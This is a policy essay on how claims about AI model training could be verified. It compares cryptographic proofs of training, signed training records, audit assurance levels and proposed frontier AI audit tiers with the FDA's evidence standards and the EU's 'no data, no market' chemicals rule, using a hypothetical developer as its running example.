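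Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that the paper does not give the size of the model. They compare its system with VeriLoRA, another fine-tuning system, which takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about 29 days, for training that takes about 40 minutes. The overhead is far greater for pretraining. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of pretraining by about 500,000.

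A different design would add only about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, its designers argue. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and procedure in advance, and publish hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the cables between machines would independently record the traffic, so that the developer could not invent a training run. An auditor would then pick random results, and the developer would have to prove only those. Nobody has built this system, and its designers expect a working version to take about 36 months. They list thirteen unsolved problems, the riskiest of which is proving how the software calculates updates to the weights. The design also does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their parameters for each token, though many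 of the most capable models now rely on the last two.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that these proofs usually reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the checker has to know which calculation the developer claims to have done. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the model's design private and disclose only a hash of it.

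Some systems prove less but need less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a committed set of weights reaches a certain score on given texts. According to Xia and colleagues, the computation needed does not depend on how long the training took, and the main calculations take about 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and a text of 512 tokens. But the proof is evidence only about the finished model and does not show how it was trained, since a model trained on pirated books could reach the same score.

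### Signed records

The least demanding approach is to record training as it happens and sign the record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that does the training itself. The developer uploads the data, a starting model and settings, but can't run its own code. The platform trains the model in a sealed environment, hashes every input and output file, and signs a list of the hashes together with details of the software used. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a model file matches the record. Producing the record took less than 0.4 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes.

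What a signature proves depends on who signs. If Moyle signs its own record, the signature shows that nobody has altered the record since, but the contents are still Moyle's word. On AIBoMGen, the platform's operator signs, so the record counts as verification if the operator is independent and nobody has broken into the platform. But developers lose flexibility, because the prototype handles only a few standard tasks with tables and images. Developers of large language models would also be unlikely to accept a platform that ran none of their own code.

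Whoever judges a claim also needs a rule for missing records. Tan and colleagues propose a gate for organisations that download models from others, which can allow a model, block it or quarantine it. When signed evidence is missing, the gate quarantines the model and lists what would fix the problem. They have not yet tested the idea, but a regulator could treat undocumented claims the same way.

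### What the checks leave open

None of these methods can detect a run that the developer never reported. Moyle could train a model on pirated books in another country, use it to write millions of pages of text, and then train its official model on those pages with perfect records. Catching this requires monitoring the computers as well as the reported run. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes tests for whether anyone is training a frontier model in a given data centre, based on the claim that work for customers naturally divides into separate compartments while frontier training cannot. These tests still depend on knowing where the data centres are.

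A faithful record can also contain false inputs. A hash shows that Moyle used a certain file, but not that Moyle had a licence for it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a secure system that can prove a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining in New York. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned or biased data in a valid format "will evade detection" on their platform. With Training Witnesses, a publisher's search finds only exact matches, so Moyle could hide a book by changing a word in every short stretch of text. Someone still has to examine the contracts and read samples of the data.

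The initial weights of a run raise a similar problem. Liu and Sharma assume that the checker can see them and would notice anything suspicious. If Moyle starts from another company's model, its own record may be complete and accurate but contain no information about what that company used to train it.

Claims about models trained before anyone kept such records are the hardest to verify. Moyle can hash its old files today, but this only shows that they existed today. If it still has the saved states, the data and the code, an inspector can rerun some segments, though the results may not match exactly without the original software and processors. If it has deleted them, the only remaining evidence about the data may be what outsiders can infer from the finished model.

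### Requiring verification only where it is feasible

Some people would conclude that the law should require verification only where it is feasible. Their best argument is that a requirement nobody can meet amounts to a ban, just as an unreachable standard of proof would. No developer could comply today with a law that demanded full verification of a large pretraining run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates, for example, that it would take one to four years to develop AI systems that examine confidential material and report only a harmless conclusion, such as whether a dataset contains stolen books.

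But developers partly determine whether verification is feasible. A training run can be checked only if the developer saved and hashed its records at the time, so a rule that excused unverifiable claims would give developers a reason not to keep records. Waiting to build verification tools would also cause problems for treaties. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools have to exist before negotiations begin, and contrast the inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 without any system of verification. The convention shows that states will sign an agreement they cannot check, but they then have to rely on each other's assurances that they are complying.

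The objection is much weaker if the law separates keeping records from checking them. Hashing data lists and saved states costs very little, so a legislature could make it part of any duty to keep training records, at least for large models. It could then require independent checks once their cost falls below a stated share of the training budget. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. If a legislature similarly capped extra training time at 10 per cent, the method in Training Witnesses, which can add as much as 19 per cent, would be somewhat over the limit.

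The lack of a feasible way to check a claim doesn't make it more likely to be true. Contracts and sworn testimony may still be enough to support a claim about book licences, but they probably aren't enough to justify publishing the weights of a model that might help with biological weapons.

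## The levels of confidence auditors give

A regulator without the staff to examine a training run may rely on an auditor's report. Auditors state a level of *assurance*, which is their degree of confidence in a statement after gathering evidence to a set procedure. They do not apply preponderance or any other legal standard. The main international rules for subjects other than past financial accounts, such as sustainability and compliance with the law, are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In 2021, 99 per cent of the world's largest audit firms used these rules or national equivalents, according to FM magazine's *IAASB approves new global sustainability assurance standard*. A newer standard is replacing them for sustainability reports.

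### Reasonable and limited assurance

An auditor gives *reasonable assurance* after reducing the risk of approving a materially wrong statement to an acceptably low level. For *limited assurance*, the auditor accepts a higher risk and does less work. To give limited assurance on Moyle's data list, an auditor might interview the data team, check that the token counts fit the size of the files, and read a few licences. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to study how Moyle keeps unapproved files out of its training data, test whether those controls are in place, and probably examine many more files. If something looks wrong during a limited assurance review, the auditor must keep investigating until it is clear whether the statement is materially wrong.

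An auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive opinion that the statement is fair, while one giving limited assurance says only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that it is materially wrong. That could be true because the auditor did not look very hard. The IAASB therefore requires the auditor to summarise the work done in a limited assurance report and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. It allows limited assurance to range from just above "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable, so two limited assurance reports with identical conclusions may rest on very different amounts of work.

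### Sufficient evidence and material errors

An auditor needs evidence that is *sufficient*, meaning there is enough of it, and *appropriate*, meaning it is relevant and reliable. The IAASB advises that evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if someone wrote it down at the time. More evidence may not make up for poor quality, so the same assurance from fifty Moyle employees would add little to that assurance from one.

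This preference for outside evidence resembles verification but is much weaker. Auditors may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. They also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant. A developer that forged a consistent set of logs might therefore obtain even reasonable assurance. An audit amounts to verification only if it includes stronger checks, such as rerunning parts of the training or asking publishers whether they signed the licences.

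Auditors look for *material* errors, meaning errors that could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended users. Size is only one consideration. Suppose Moyle reports 9.9 × 10^24 operations but used 10.1 × 10^24. The error is only 2 per cent, but it is material because it hides that Moyle crossed the European threshold. If Moyle reported 4 × 10^24 and used 5 × 10^24, the percentage error would be ten times larger but might not matter to the regulator. Materiality is the same at both levels of assurance, but an auditor giving limited assurance is less likely to find a material error.

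Whether an error is material also depends on the audit's intended users. Auditors normally consider what users need as a group, so an auditor writing for investors might treat a few pirated books as immaterial, even though auditors should treat an error as more likely to be material if it involves breaking the law. A regulator that commissions an audit can avoid this by stating in advance how large an error it wants the auditor to find.

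### What an auditor could sign for Moyle

An auditor needs clear criteria before accepting the work, so Moyle would have to define "licensed", for example as covered by a written contract with the rights-holder. The auditor can then give a separate conclusion on each claim, at different levels of assurance.

The claim about safety testing is the easiest. Suppose the auditor inspects the test logs, repeats a sample of the tests on the same version of the model, and interviews the graders. The auditor could give reasonable assurance:

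> In our opinion, Moyle's statement that it tested version 4 of the model in March for help with biological weapons, and that its graders found no useful answers, is fairly stated in all material respects.

This opinion covers what Moyle did and recorded. To say that the tests were difficult enough, the auditor would need agreed criteria for a good test.

For the data claim, the auditor reads the contracts for five of Moyle's twenty datasets, interviews the data team and looks through the storage logs. That might support limited assurance:

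> Based on the interviews and inspections described above, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Moyle trained version 4 on a material amount of unlicensed data.

If the auditor found that one small dataset had no licence, they would have to give a *qualified* conclusion, using the words "except for" and describing the problem. If half the datasets had no licence, the auditor would give an *adverse* conclusion, saying that Moyle's statement was not fair.

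The computing claim is harder. The auditor can add up the operations in the Irish logs but cannot see whether Moyle rented processors elsewhere. Since a hidden run could make the whole figure wrong, the auditor should *disclaim* a conclusion:

> We were unable to examine all the computing available to Moyle, so we express no conclusion on its statement about the total.

Moyle could instead ask for an opinion that the recorded run in Ireland took 8 × 10^24 operations. An auditor could probably give reasonable assurance on that, but the regulator would still not know the total.

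All these conclusions cover the period up to the date of the report, and the auditor has no duty to do further work afterwards. A true claim about how Moyle trained version 4 will stay true, but Moyle may train the model further and show customers the old report. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. Gomez, Buick and colleagues judge that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, and assurance about a company's governance slowest. An auditor can help customers tell which version the report covers by including a hash of the exact model files.

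### Does assurance correspond to a legal standard?

The levels of assurance describe a procedure and the risk that remains after it. They don't fix the probability that a claim is true, so limited assurance can't be equated with preponderance, or reasonable assurance with clear and convincing evidence. There is some basis for the comparison, because the IAASB says that users generally need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences for them, and the formula A / (A + R) has the same implication.

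The IAASB calls the remaining risk *engagement risk*. It combines the chance that the statement was materially wrong before the audit with the chance that the auditor would then miss the error. Auditors do not usually put numbers on these chances, which the IAASB describes as matters of judgement, but a numerical example shows why the levels of confidence do not match legal standards.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that Moyle's claim is materially wrong, and the auditor would miss 10 per cent of false claims. The engagement risk is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. Another developer has a history of misleading regulators, so there is an 80 per cent chance that its claim is materially wrong. Its auditor works harder and would miss only 3.75 per cent of false claims, so the engagement risk is also 3 per cent. Both auditors sign the same positive opinion. If neither would ever reject a true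 claim, Moyle's claim is then about 96 per cent likely to be true, and the other developer's about 87 per cent. A regulator that wants to be 90 per cent sure could rely only on the opinion about Moyle's claim.

The confidence that limited assurance gives varies even more. If a brief review would catch only 40 per cent of false claims, a clean report raises the probability that Moyle's claim is true from 0.7 to about 0.8, which may satisfy even the clear and convincing standard. It raises the probability for the other developer's claim from 0.2 to only 0.29, so that claim is still probably false.

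When there is little evidence, a court must still decide the case, but an auditor can decline to give a conclusion, which leaves the regulator to decide what happens next.

A regulator should therefore treat an audit report as evidence and apply its own standard of proof. To weigh that evidence, it needs to know how often auditors approve false claims. It could plant known errors in practice records and count how many auditors find them.

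### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed scale for AI companies. In the audits it defines, outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The scheme is mainly for companies that keep their weights private, so only part of it would apply to Moyle after it published its model.

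They use "verification" to mean any confirmation that a claim is true, including a claim about training compute. An audit that verifies a claim in their sense may still depend partly on the developer's word.

They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model, some for internal use only, and the one the auditor tested may be the safest. The AI Assurance Level (AAL) determines how much of the company the auditor sees. The dates and costs below are rough estimates from January 2026.

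| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could still miss | Feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an interface, some internal documents, written statements about training | Any intentional concealment | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, computing records, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
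| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, detailed computing records, all relevant staff | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware tests, inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to cheat, unknown flaws in cryptography | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

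Brundage and colleagues based their dates for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. When they published the scheme, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which might mean companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. AAL-4 is for situations where nobody can assume the developer is honest, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

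The recommended minimum, AAL-1, offers little assurance about training claims because the auditor takes the company's statements about training largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own safety tests. This could support Moyle's testing claim, but the auditor could still miss a secret training run. Brundage and colleagues don't expect an auditor to be able to write that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold" until AAL-3. Moyle's regulator would need a conclusion like that to rely on the claim about total computing.

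Developers have good reason to hesitate to give this much access, since a leak could expose their weights and trade secrets. Gomez and colleagues describe the same trade-off for internal auditors, who report to the company's board. To reduce that risk, auditors can work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, as advisers sometimes do before a merger. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only with small models not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference. Under the IAASB rules, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or resign.

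There are also too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that few people have the right mix of skills, and that the companies they would audit often offer them lucrative jobs. One solution is to combine accountants, security testers and AI researchers in one team. The IAASB already allows auditors to use outside experts, and has amended its rules on this for assurance work beginning on or after 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026). But the lead auditor remains responsible for the conclusion and must judge whether the expert's work is adequate. An accountant may find that difficult if the work involves repeating part of a training run.

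Even a well-staffed team's report can soon go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose *live certification*, in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changes significantly, the certificate is automatically flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviews the change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger this.

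Auditors have made little visible use of the scale so far. Brundage and colleagues count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, among the first AAL-1 audits. METR examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, including the methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. The review predates the scale and was not meant to check how Anthropic trained the models. No audit published in 2026 appears to state an AAL, although AAL-2 was supposed to be feasible by now.

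### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, alongside the paper. AVERI is a non-profit think tank that promotes outside audits but does not plan to conduct them. Kahn reports that it had raised $7.5 million. Its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that sees audits as a way to check compliance with its own standards. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models or test products, and these organisations could gain business if audits became common.

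These interests are a reason to be cautious about the claim that the industry needs more audits. They are less of a reason to distrust the descriptions of what each level can miss, which are quite frank. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count AAL-1 as an audit. Their judgement that METR's review reached AAL-1 should be treated with more caution, because three of them work at METR.

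Payment creates a more direct conflict of interest. The IAASB allows a company to hire its own auditor, as long as the auditor is independent both in fact and in appearance. But an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard accounting scandals as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, the usual warning sign is a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. There are so few frontier AI companies that a specialised auditor might struggle to keep every client below that share.

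Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares directly in the company they audit, and would require a waiting period when people move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit. This could be an insurer, or a regulator using a common fund or a levy on the industry. They do not choose among these options because there is little evidence about which works best. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, but only of risks they cover. An insurer whose policy excludes copyright claims would lose nothing if an auditor overlooked Moyle's pirated books. A fund run by the regulator would suit training claims better, since the regulator could decide which claims the auditor should examine.

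This problem was still unresolved in September 2026, when the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* observed that safety claims rested entirely on tests run by developers or by vendors the developers had chosen. It proposed a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want a body that inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the auditors, but has a commercial interest in the answer as head of a firm that sells AI assurance.

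A weak audit could be worse than none if it protected the developer in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Some policymakers have considered limiting a developer's liability if it submits to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

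## How drug regulators demand proof

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Some people want a similar system for AI models. Drug law places the burden of proof on the manufacturer and specifies the kind of evidence required, but it requires less certainty from experts than one might expect.

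### Substantial evidence

From 1938, manufacturers had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, but the agency could consider only safety. An application took effect automatically unless the agency refused it. In 1962, Congress told the FDA to reject any drug without "substantial evidence" that it works. The law, quoted in FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts that would allow such experts to fairly conclude that the drug does what its label claims.

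Many people recover without treatment or feel better because they expect to, so a controlled investigation compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. The FDA's early regulations, described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973), required a written plan covering the study's purpose, the choice of patients, the steps taken to limit bias, the comparison group and the method of analysis. The drug also had to be standardized in identity, strength, quality, purity and form. The agency would not consider isolated case reports.

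This rule excludes evidence that might win a civil trial. If 500 honest doctors testified that their patients had improved on a drug, a jury could easily find it more likely than not that the drug works, but the FDA would still have to reject it.

The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) explains that Congress had considered requiring a "preponderance" of evidence for drugs but chose "substantial" as a milder term, meaning the view of "a responsible body of qualified opinion". A drug could therefore pass even if many other experts remained unconvinced. In *Steadman*, however, the Supreme Court read "substantial evidence" in the general law on federal agencies to mean a preponderance. A legislature that borrowed the phrase for AI would have to define it.

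A controlled trial has one of the two features of verification, because a useless drug would probably fail it. But the manufacturer usually pays for the trial and reports the results, so the FDA still has to trust the company unless someone checks the data.

### Drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to most drugs that the FDA had already cleared as safe. One was Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning recommended for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. The FDA had told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to support these claims, but had to clear the drug because it could then judge only safety.

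After 1962, expert panels reviewed the evidence for all such drugs. Hynson sent a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. The panel was not persuaded, and the FDA withdrew approval of Hynson's drug without a hearing.

The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer has the burden of proof at this stage too, so the FDA did not have to show that Lutrexin was useless. The agency could also refuse a hearing to a company that had no controlled study to offer, since the company would be certain to lose. The justices thought this fair because manufacturers had "full and precise notice of the evidence they must present". But most of them ruled that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

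The panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs. They found that 70 per cent of the claims lacked substantial evidence, and that only 434 drugs were effective for every use the manufacturer claimed. Some of the other drugs may have worked, but nobody had tested them properly.

Congress gave manufacturers two years to collect evidence before they could lose approval on these grounds. The delay was useful because a company could run a new trial of an old drug. A similar delay would help Moyle much less if it had already deleted its training logs. Moyle could repeat its safety tests, but it could not recreate a genuine record of which books it had used.

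### One trial or two

The FDA generally read the 1962 standard as requiring two controlled trials. In 1997, Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to a later FDA notice.

One reason to require two trials is that a useless drug is less likely to pass both by luck. Researchers commonly set the threshold for success so that such a drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial. If the two trials are independent, its chance of passing both is 1/40 × 1/40, or 1 in 1,600.

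How much confidence a pass justifies also depends on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose an effective drug has a 90 per cent chance of passing each trial and an ineffective one has a 2.5 per cent chance. A pass is then 36 times as likely if the drug works as if it does not. If only one in ten similar drugs works, one favourable trial raises the probability that this one does from 10 to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent. If half of them work, one favourable trial raises it to 97 per cent.

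The 1 in 1,600 figure also holds only if a useless drug can pass a trial by luck alone. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the trial's design has a flaw that makes any drug look good, a useless drug passes one trial about 1 time in 22, and two trials of the same design about 1 time in 49. The second trial cannot expose a flaw it shares with the first, so the FDA considers two trials of different designs potentially more persuasive than two identical ones.

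A company could also keep running trials until it had two favourable results. With 20 trials of a useless drug, it would have about a 9 per cent chance of getting at least two by luck. The FDA therefore considers all relevant trials, and a well-run trial that finds no benefit can undermine the favourable ones. A regulator judging an AI developer's safety tests would also need to see the unfavourable results.

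In February 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, and a senior official, Vinay Prasad, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default requirement for drug approval. They argue in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026) that researchers now understand much better how drugs act on the body, and that two badly designed trials can give false assurance. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. The FDA could still require a second trial, for example if nobody knows exactly how a drug works.

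The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs is a smaller change than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the most common number of studies behind a new approval had already fallen to one in 2017. Kaplan worries that the evidence for safety and effectiveness is getting weaker. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, points out that Prasad and Makary offered no evidence for the "surge in drug development" they expected. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials objected to how the agency developed and announced the policy.

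The FDA's draft guidance of June 2026 is more careful than the February article. If a company has only one trial, the agency generally expects that trial to be "highly persuasive" or to be backed by strong supporting evidence, such as controlled trials in a closely related disease. The agency also recognises that the usual 1 in 40 threshold may be too weak for a single trial of an unpromising drug, as the arithmetic suggests. But Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* notes that the draft drops a 2019 statement that two trials are more convincing than one.

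The draft does not bind anyone, and the FDA took comments on it until 22 September, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2026). Makary had resigned in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, disowned some of the policies Makary had announced in journal articles (RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*), and then resigned too. *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will take over. A critic in Congress complained in a statement to the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that researchers could no longer tell what was official policy. An agency can interpret the same statutory standard quite differently from one year to the next, so a legislature that wants a stable rule for AI should put the main requirements in the statute.

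The FDA also accepts more uncertainty for some diseases. If an illness is fatal and has no good treatment, rejecting a drug that works leads to more deaths, and many patients say they would accept weaker evidence to get a drug earlier. For these diseases, R is larger in the formula A / (A + R), so the threshold is lower. The agency still requires substantial evidence, but it may accept a smaller trial or a less strict statistical test.

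### When the regulator distrusts the data

All these calculations depend on the company having reported its results honestly. FDA inspectors visit some of a trial's clinics and compare the company's figures with the *source records*, such as patients' charts and laboratory reports. They check only a sample, so the agency also needs a policy for companies it has caught submitting unreliable data.

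It adopted one after a scandal over generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. Congressional investigators began looking into the industry in July 1988. By 1991, they and the FDA had found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug companies, and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. Every company that had paid an FDA employee had also submitted fraudulent data. When investigators found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, they usually found more in its others.

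The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991), now known as the *Application Integrity Policy*, applies when a pattern of wrongful conduct raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data. The FDA then generally stops its scientific review of the affected applications until it establishes whether the data are valid. It does not need a criminal conviction or proof of intent, because "sloppiness and inadvertent errors" can also make data unreliable.

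To regain the FDA's trust, a company ordinarily has to remove those responsible from FDA-regulated work and hire outside consultants to help look for further problems. The consultants send their reports to the FDA and the company at the same time. The company also has to commit to a plan for preventing further wrongdoing, and FDA inspectors return to check whether it has carried out the plan. If an application contains fraudulent data, the company normally has to submit a replacement, and its most senior official has to certify that the new application is accurate.

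Some companies objected that suspending review amounted to banning them without a hearing. The FDA replied that a suspension only postpones its decision. That is legally true, but the practical effect may be much the same for a company that cannot sell its drug in the meantime. The policy lets officials continue reviewing important new treatments while they check the data.

The table shows why the FDA does not simply ask a suspect company for another trial. It uses the same numbers as before and adds a 10 per cent chance that the company would invent favourable results for every trial, whether or not the drug works.

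| Evidence | Chance the drug works, if 1 in 10 such drugs do | Chance the drug works, if half do |
|---|---|---|
| One favourable trial, honest data | 80% | 97% |
| Two favourable trials, honest data | 99% | 99.9% |
| One favourable trial, 10% chance of invention | 45% | 88% |
| Two favourable trials, 10% chance of invention | 48% | 89% |

A second trial removes most of the remaining doubt if the data are honest, but it adds almost nothing if the company is suspected of fabrication, since a company willing to fabricate one result would probably fabricate another. An inspection that made fabrication less likely would then be far more useful than another trial.

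A regulator could treat training claims the same way. If it found a pattern of false token counts for one of Moyle's models, it could stop relying on Moyle's figures for the others until outside reviewers had checked the logs. It would not have to prove that Moyle lied about each model. But the FDA's policy works because a company cannot sell a drug until the agency approves it. If Moyle could release its models without approval, it would lose little when a regulator stopped relying on its figures.

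### How far the comparison holds

Drug companies, like AI developers, know more about their products than anyone else. But the FDA's methods may not work for training claims, because clinical trials have several features that these claims mostly lack.

The most important difference between claims about drugs and claims about training is that researchers can repeat a drug trial. Whether a drug prevents heart attacks is a general question that anyone with enough money can test again on new patients. The claim that Moyle trained on a pirated library in March concerns a single past event, and an inspector can rerun parts of the training only from records that Moyle kept. The closest equivalent in drug regulation is whether the patients in a trial existed and received the reported doses. AI regulators therefore have more to learn from the FDA's inspections and integrity policy than from the two-trial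 convention.

Trials also measure outcomes that most people agree matter, such as survival. When researchers use a substitute, such as a blood test, the FDA wants evidence that it predicts how patients will fare. A model's score on questions about pathogens is also a substitute for measuring how much the model would help a real attacker, but the link between the two is much less certain. That uncertainty is a serious problem for a claim that a model is safe, but less so for a claim about which tests Moyle ran.

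Researchers have to choose their main outcome and method of analysis before they see the results, which stops them from picking whichever analysis makes the drug look best. AI developers could easily do the same for safety tests by registering the questions, the model version and the pass mark in advance. Some verification schemes already use the nearest equivalent for training data, in which the developer commits to a list of sources in advance.

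A drug is also a fixed product, whereas developers often change their models. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) argues that FDA-style approval, applied simplistically, would suit the most advanced models badly, partly because the product is hard to define. This is less of a problem for checking how a model was trained than for approving it, because a hash can identify the exact version that a claim describes.

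Carpenter and Ezell also argue that AI's harms are deeply uncertain and could spread. A drug mainly endangers the people who take it, and the FDA can estimate that danger by observing patients in a trial. A biological weapon made with an AI model's help could kill people who had never used the model, and no trial could measure how likely that is.

### The dispute over an FDA for AI

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes growing support among industry leaders and regulators in early 2023 for checking AI systems before release. In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that officials were considering an order requiring advanced models to be "proven safe", and compared this to FDA review. The White House soon appeared to soften its position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without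 Improving Safety* (2026). President Trump's executive order in June set up voluntary evaluations, and its text says it should not be read as creating a licensing system, as the Cato Institute (2026) reports.

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) wants AI vetting to be mandatory, as it is for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Sexton considers the $15 million budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates models, too small for systematic work. That budget is half the lowest price Prasad and Makary give for a single drug trial. Drug companies pay for their own trials, so the comparison is slightly unfair, but an agency that made AI developers pay for tests would still need staff who could judge the results.

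Opponents mostly argue that delay does harm. The FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. According to the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, experts estimate that this and related delays cause thousands of deaths a year. People who die because a drug was not approved are hard to identify, so officials may well give too little weight to false rejections. But the essay is advocacy, and an estimate of lives lost to delay leaves out the harm that the FDA prevented by keeping useless or dangerous drugs off the market. That harm could be considerable, given that 70 per cent of older claims lacked good evidence.

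A three-year delay would be far more disruptive for AI than for drugs, because the model would probably be obsolete before anyone could use it. This is mainly an argument against long safety trials, though. Checking a training claim could be much quicker if the developer has kept good records.

The Cato Institute also fears that an AI agency would punish companies the government disliked, particularly since models produce speech. Sexton sees a similar danger in the voluntary system, because the White House can make decisions case by case. Drug law offers a partial answer to both concerns. When a statute or regulation lists the evidence a company must produce, officials have less room to invent a reason for refusal, and a court can check whether the company produced that evidence.

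## How environmental regulators shift the burden

The FDA can examine every new drug because only a few dozen reach it each year. Environmental regulators deal with tens of thousands of chemicals and many chimneys and drainpipes, most of which no inspector will ever visit, so environmental laws often specify what happens when a company has no evidence or has reported evidence against itself.

### No data, no market

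The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to submit evidence about a substance before they sell it. Its Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), prohibits companies from making or selling a substance in the EU until they have completed any required registration. Companies that make or import at least a tonne of a substance a year generally must register it. To do so, they send the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) a dossier on the substance's properties and hazards, and larger quantities require more tests.

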